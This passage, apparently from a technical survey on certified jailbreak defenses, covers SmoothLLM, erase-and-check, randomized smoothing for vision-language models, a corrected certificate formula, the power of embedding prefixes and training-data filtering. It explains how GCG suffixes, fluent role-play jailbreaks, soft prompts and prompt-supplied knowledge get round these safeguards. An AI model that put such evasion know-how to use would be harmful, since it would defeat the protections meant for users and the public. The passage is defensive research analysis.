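SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than the one for erase-and-check, which covers every suffix up to a given length. SmoothLLM's covers only suffixes that are fragile in the stated way, and a developer can't use the proof to predict whether the next attack will use such a suffix. In experiments, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. PAIR, which rewords the request, still worked about half as often as before on Vicuna and GPT-4.

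Even GCG suffixes don't quite satisfy the assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that an attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly chosen characters, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. Their revised certificate allows for a small probability that the attack survives. That is more realistic, but the probability comes from attacks that researchers have already run, so a new kind of attack could exceed it.

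Fluent jailbreaks cause a more basic problem for both methods. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six open-weight models on 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, that use role-play, invented scenarios and similar devices. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check.

These small differences don't mean much. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with it, so the figures must partly reflect variation between runs or differences in setup. The average is more informative, since it stayed the same whether erase-and-check removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The harmful intent runs through the whole story, so no deletion leaves a plain request. As with perplexity filters, an attacker needs only typed text to break the conditions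 of both guarantees.

### Certificates for pictures

Researchers developed a similar voting method, randomized smoothing, for image classifiers before they adapted it to text. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of a picture and takes the majority label. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that label, no change to the picture smaller than

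$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker finds the change, only about its size.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, applied this to LLaVA 1.6. A chatbot's replies are not labels, so they had another model classify each reply as harmful or harmless. The defender can't know $p$ exactly, so they have to estimate a lower limit from a sample. With $\sigma = 0.5$, even a unanimous vote among 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 1.6.

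That is a very small change. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. If those values run from 0 to 1, changing each by 16 of the 255 levels, the tightest limit in the 2023 attack on MiniGPT-4 described earlier, moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 24, or fifteen times the certified radius. An attacker who uploads a completely different picture goes much further outside that radius.

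The certificate also holds the text fixed, so every new question needs its own certificate. Some harmful requests could not be certified as safe because LLaVA mostly gave harmful replies to the noisy pictures. Sampling is slow too. A certificate based on 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds on four graphics processors. With 100 copies it took 2.8 seconds, but the average radius was about half that with 10,000 copies.

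Developers can also add noise to embeddings. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes a defense that adds noise to the embeddings of several copies of a prompt and combines the model's predictions token by token. A certified radius in embedding space would have the same limitation as one for pictures. The soft prompts that overcame circuit breakers had no size limit, so they could lie outside any radius.

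### Changing text and picture together

An attacker who can change both the text and the picture may succeed even if the developer has a certificate for each. Suppose a safeguard takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a request, and 60% of the copies get the label "unsafe". If the worst permitted change to either input can switch 8% of the votes, either change alone leaves at least 52% for "unsafe", but both together can reduce that share to 44%.

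Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derived a certificate that covers both changes at once. They tested it on a safety classifier with pairs in which the text and the picture were each harmless alone but hateful together. For examples that at least one method could certify, the average guarantees were:

| Certificate | Picture radius | Added suffix tokens |
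|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

Covering both inputs therefore had little downside compared with covering one. But almost no examples could be certified against five or more added tokens, and the GCG attack typically adds about 20. If the attacker could change any tokens in the prompt instead of adding a suffix, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 changed tokens. Changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a certificate that covered many more changes would have to classify some harmless prompts as unsafe.

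The picture radii are larger than the one calculated for LLaVA partly because this classifier labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies look unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

Making these guarantees much larger would take information about how the classifier works inside, not just better mathematics. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a bound for yes-or-no classifiers that no other method can improve on if it uses only the classifier's votes on the original input.

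### A certificate that depends on the interface

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the attacker can change words in the user's message but "cannot alter the immutable structural template enforced by the application interface". This assumption fails if the attacker can write the start of the model's answer, or if the server lets clients supply the speaker markers as embeddings.

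Their method shows the model the full template but only $k$ randomly chosen tokens of an $N$-token message, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has changed $R$ tokens, the probability that none of them is visible is

$$P_0 = \binom{N-R}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Let $p_A$ be the majority's share of the votes and $p_B$ the minority's. Cheng and colleagues certify the result when $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0$, but this condition is too weak. For example, suppose a message has four tokens, shown one at a time, and three lead to a refusal and one to compliance. For $R = 2$, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0, so the refusal meets the condition. But an attacker who changes two of the three refusal tokens can still make the vote three to one for compliance.

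A fraction $1 - P_0$ of the samples contain a changed token, and each of these can switch its vote from one side to the other, so the condition should be $p_A - p_B > 2(1 - P_0)$. For a message of 100 tokens with 10 visible at a time and 95% of the votes in agreement, the published formula certifies robustness to up to 24 changed tokens, while the corrected one certifies robustness to up to 5.

The defense may still work well in practice. Cheng and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, an experimental result that doesn't depend on the formula.

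### What a prefix can make a model do

None of these certificates covers an attacker who can put any embeddings in front of a request. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studied what such a prefix can do in principle.

Researchers have constructed a transformer in which a single embedding can select any of the $V^N$ possible $N$-token outputs, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, while a single text token can select at most $V$ of them. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and a ten-token output, an embedding could select from about $10^{51}$ outputs and a text token from at most 128,256.

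A prefix also has a limitation that fine-tuning doesn't. In an attention layer, position $i$ gives each position $j$ in the request a weight $A_{ij}$ and adds up their values $v_j$, so its output is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The weights have to sum to 1. If a prefix with value $v_s$ takes a share $a_i$ of the attention, the new output is

$$o_i' = (1 - a_i)\,o_i + a_i v_s.$$

The prefix dilutes the old output and pushes it toward $v_s$, but it doesn't change how the remaining attention is divided within the request, so a word that got twice as much attention as another still does. Fine-tuning can change the weights that determine this division. A prefix can affect the division indirectly in later layers, because it has already changed the representations those layers receive.

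Petrov and colleagues tested the limitation on a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning could teach it to sort in descending order, but a learned prefix could not. When they trained a model on several tasks, a prefix could select which one it performed. This suggests that prefixes are better at bringing out skills a model already has than at teaching new ones.

The same researchers then proved a result that seems to contradict this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, to any accuracy, if the prefix is long enough. With many prefix vectors, the formula becomes

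$$o_i' = \Big(1 - \sum_k a_{ik}\Big)\,o_i + \sum_k a_{ik} v_k,$$

and the input at position $i$ determines how much attention each vector gets. The prefix can then work like a look-up table, in which different inputs retrieve different answers. Text can't do this as freely because each entry has to be the embedding of a real token.

The two results are compatible. The limitation applies to a given model whose attention may not suit the new task. The universal result shows that, with certain weights, a model can be made to do anything by a prefix, though the prefix may have to be extremely long. An ordinary chat model was not trained to have such weights. But the universal result does rule out a general proof that prefixes are harmless because they don't change a model's weights.

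A prefix can easily overcome refusal training because the model already has the ability to answer, and the prefix only has to bring it out. Knowledge the model never had should be harder to obtain, unless the prefix contains it. Similarly, in the image-generator experiments described earlier, learned words worked much worse for characters that were rare or absent in the training data.

### Filtering the training data

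Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this to try to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of open-weight models. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data, so they could compare models that differed mainly in their training data.

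The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing defenses added after training could withstand.

Although the attack was long, it took little compute. Training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations here, which one high-end graphics processor can do in less than a day. Someone trying to restore the knowledge would have more trouble collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text, and this defense relies mainly on that difficulty.

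Casper and colleagues, whose review shares authors with *Deep Ignorance*, report that filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents.

The protection failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models could use it to answer questions. They had learned general language and reasoning skills from the rest of the data, and these also work on new material. An attacker who runs the model can therefore supply the missing information by connecting it to a search engine or a collection of papers. A hosted service can filter what its search tool returns, but it then depends on a moderation layer again.

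Filtering a fact out of the training data removes the need to guard every route by which someone might extract it from the model. It does not stop someone from supplying the fact, for which a plain text prompt is enough.

### Filtering larger models

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite a second team that used it to greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological risks, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, where it was ineffective. The difference is hard to explain because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computation they spent on filtering.

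How well filtering works seems to depend on the subject. According to the review, it works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. A model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text, so removing the worst examples may leave plenty of others. Cybersecurity is also difficult to filter, because much of what an attacker needs to know about a flaw is also needed to fix it.

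Filtering training data is also harder at scale. A filter has to work in many languages and on pictures as well as text, and a developer may not discover a mistake until the end of a long and expensive training run. Larger models may also learn more from each example, so the few documents a filter misses could affect them more than they affected the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Working out what the data left out

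A capable model might also rederive the missing knowledge, because language models can combine scattered evidence from their training data into conclusions that appear in no single document. In a 2024 experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although none of the fine-tuning examples included its name.

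How well a model can work out knowledge left out of its training probably depends on the kind of knowledge. It can't deduce an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthplace, without some evidence. It has a better chance with a technical procedure, which partly follows from general principles that a useful model has to learn anyway. Better reasoning makes each guess more likely to be right, and a model that can run experiments or use software tools can also test its guesses.

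Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are far weaker than current frontier models, so their failure to recover the missing knowledge is little evidence about what a frontier model could work out. A better test would be to train a strong reasoning model without a field's hazardous literature, give it the general textbooks and plenty of time, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on the unfiltered data.
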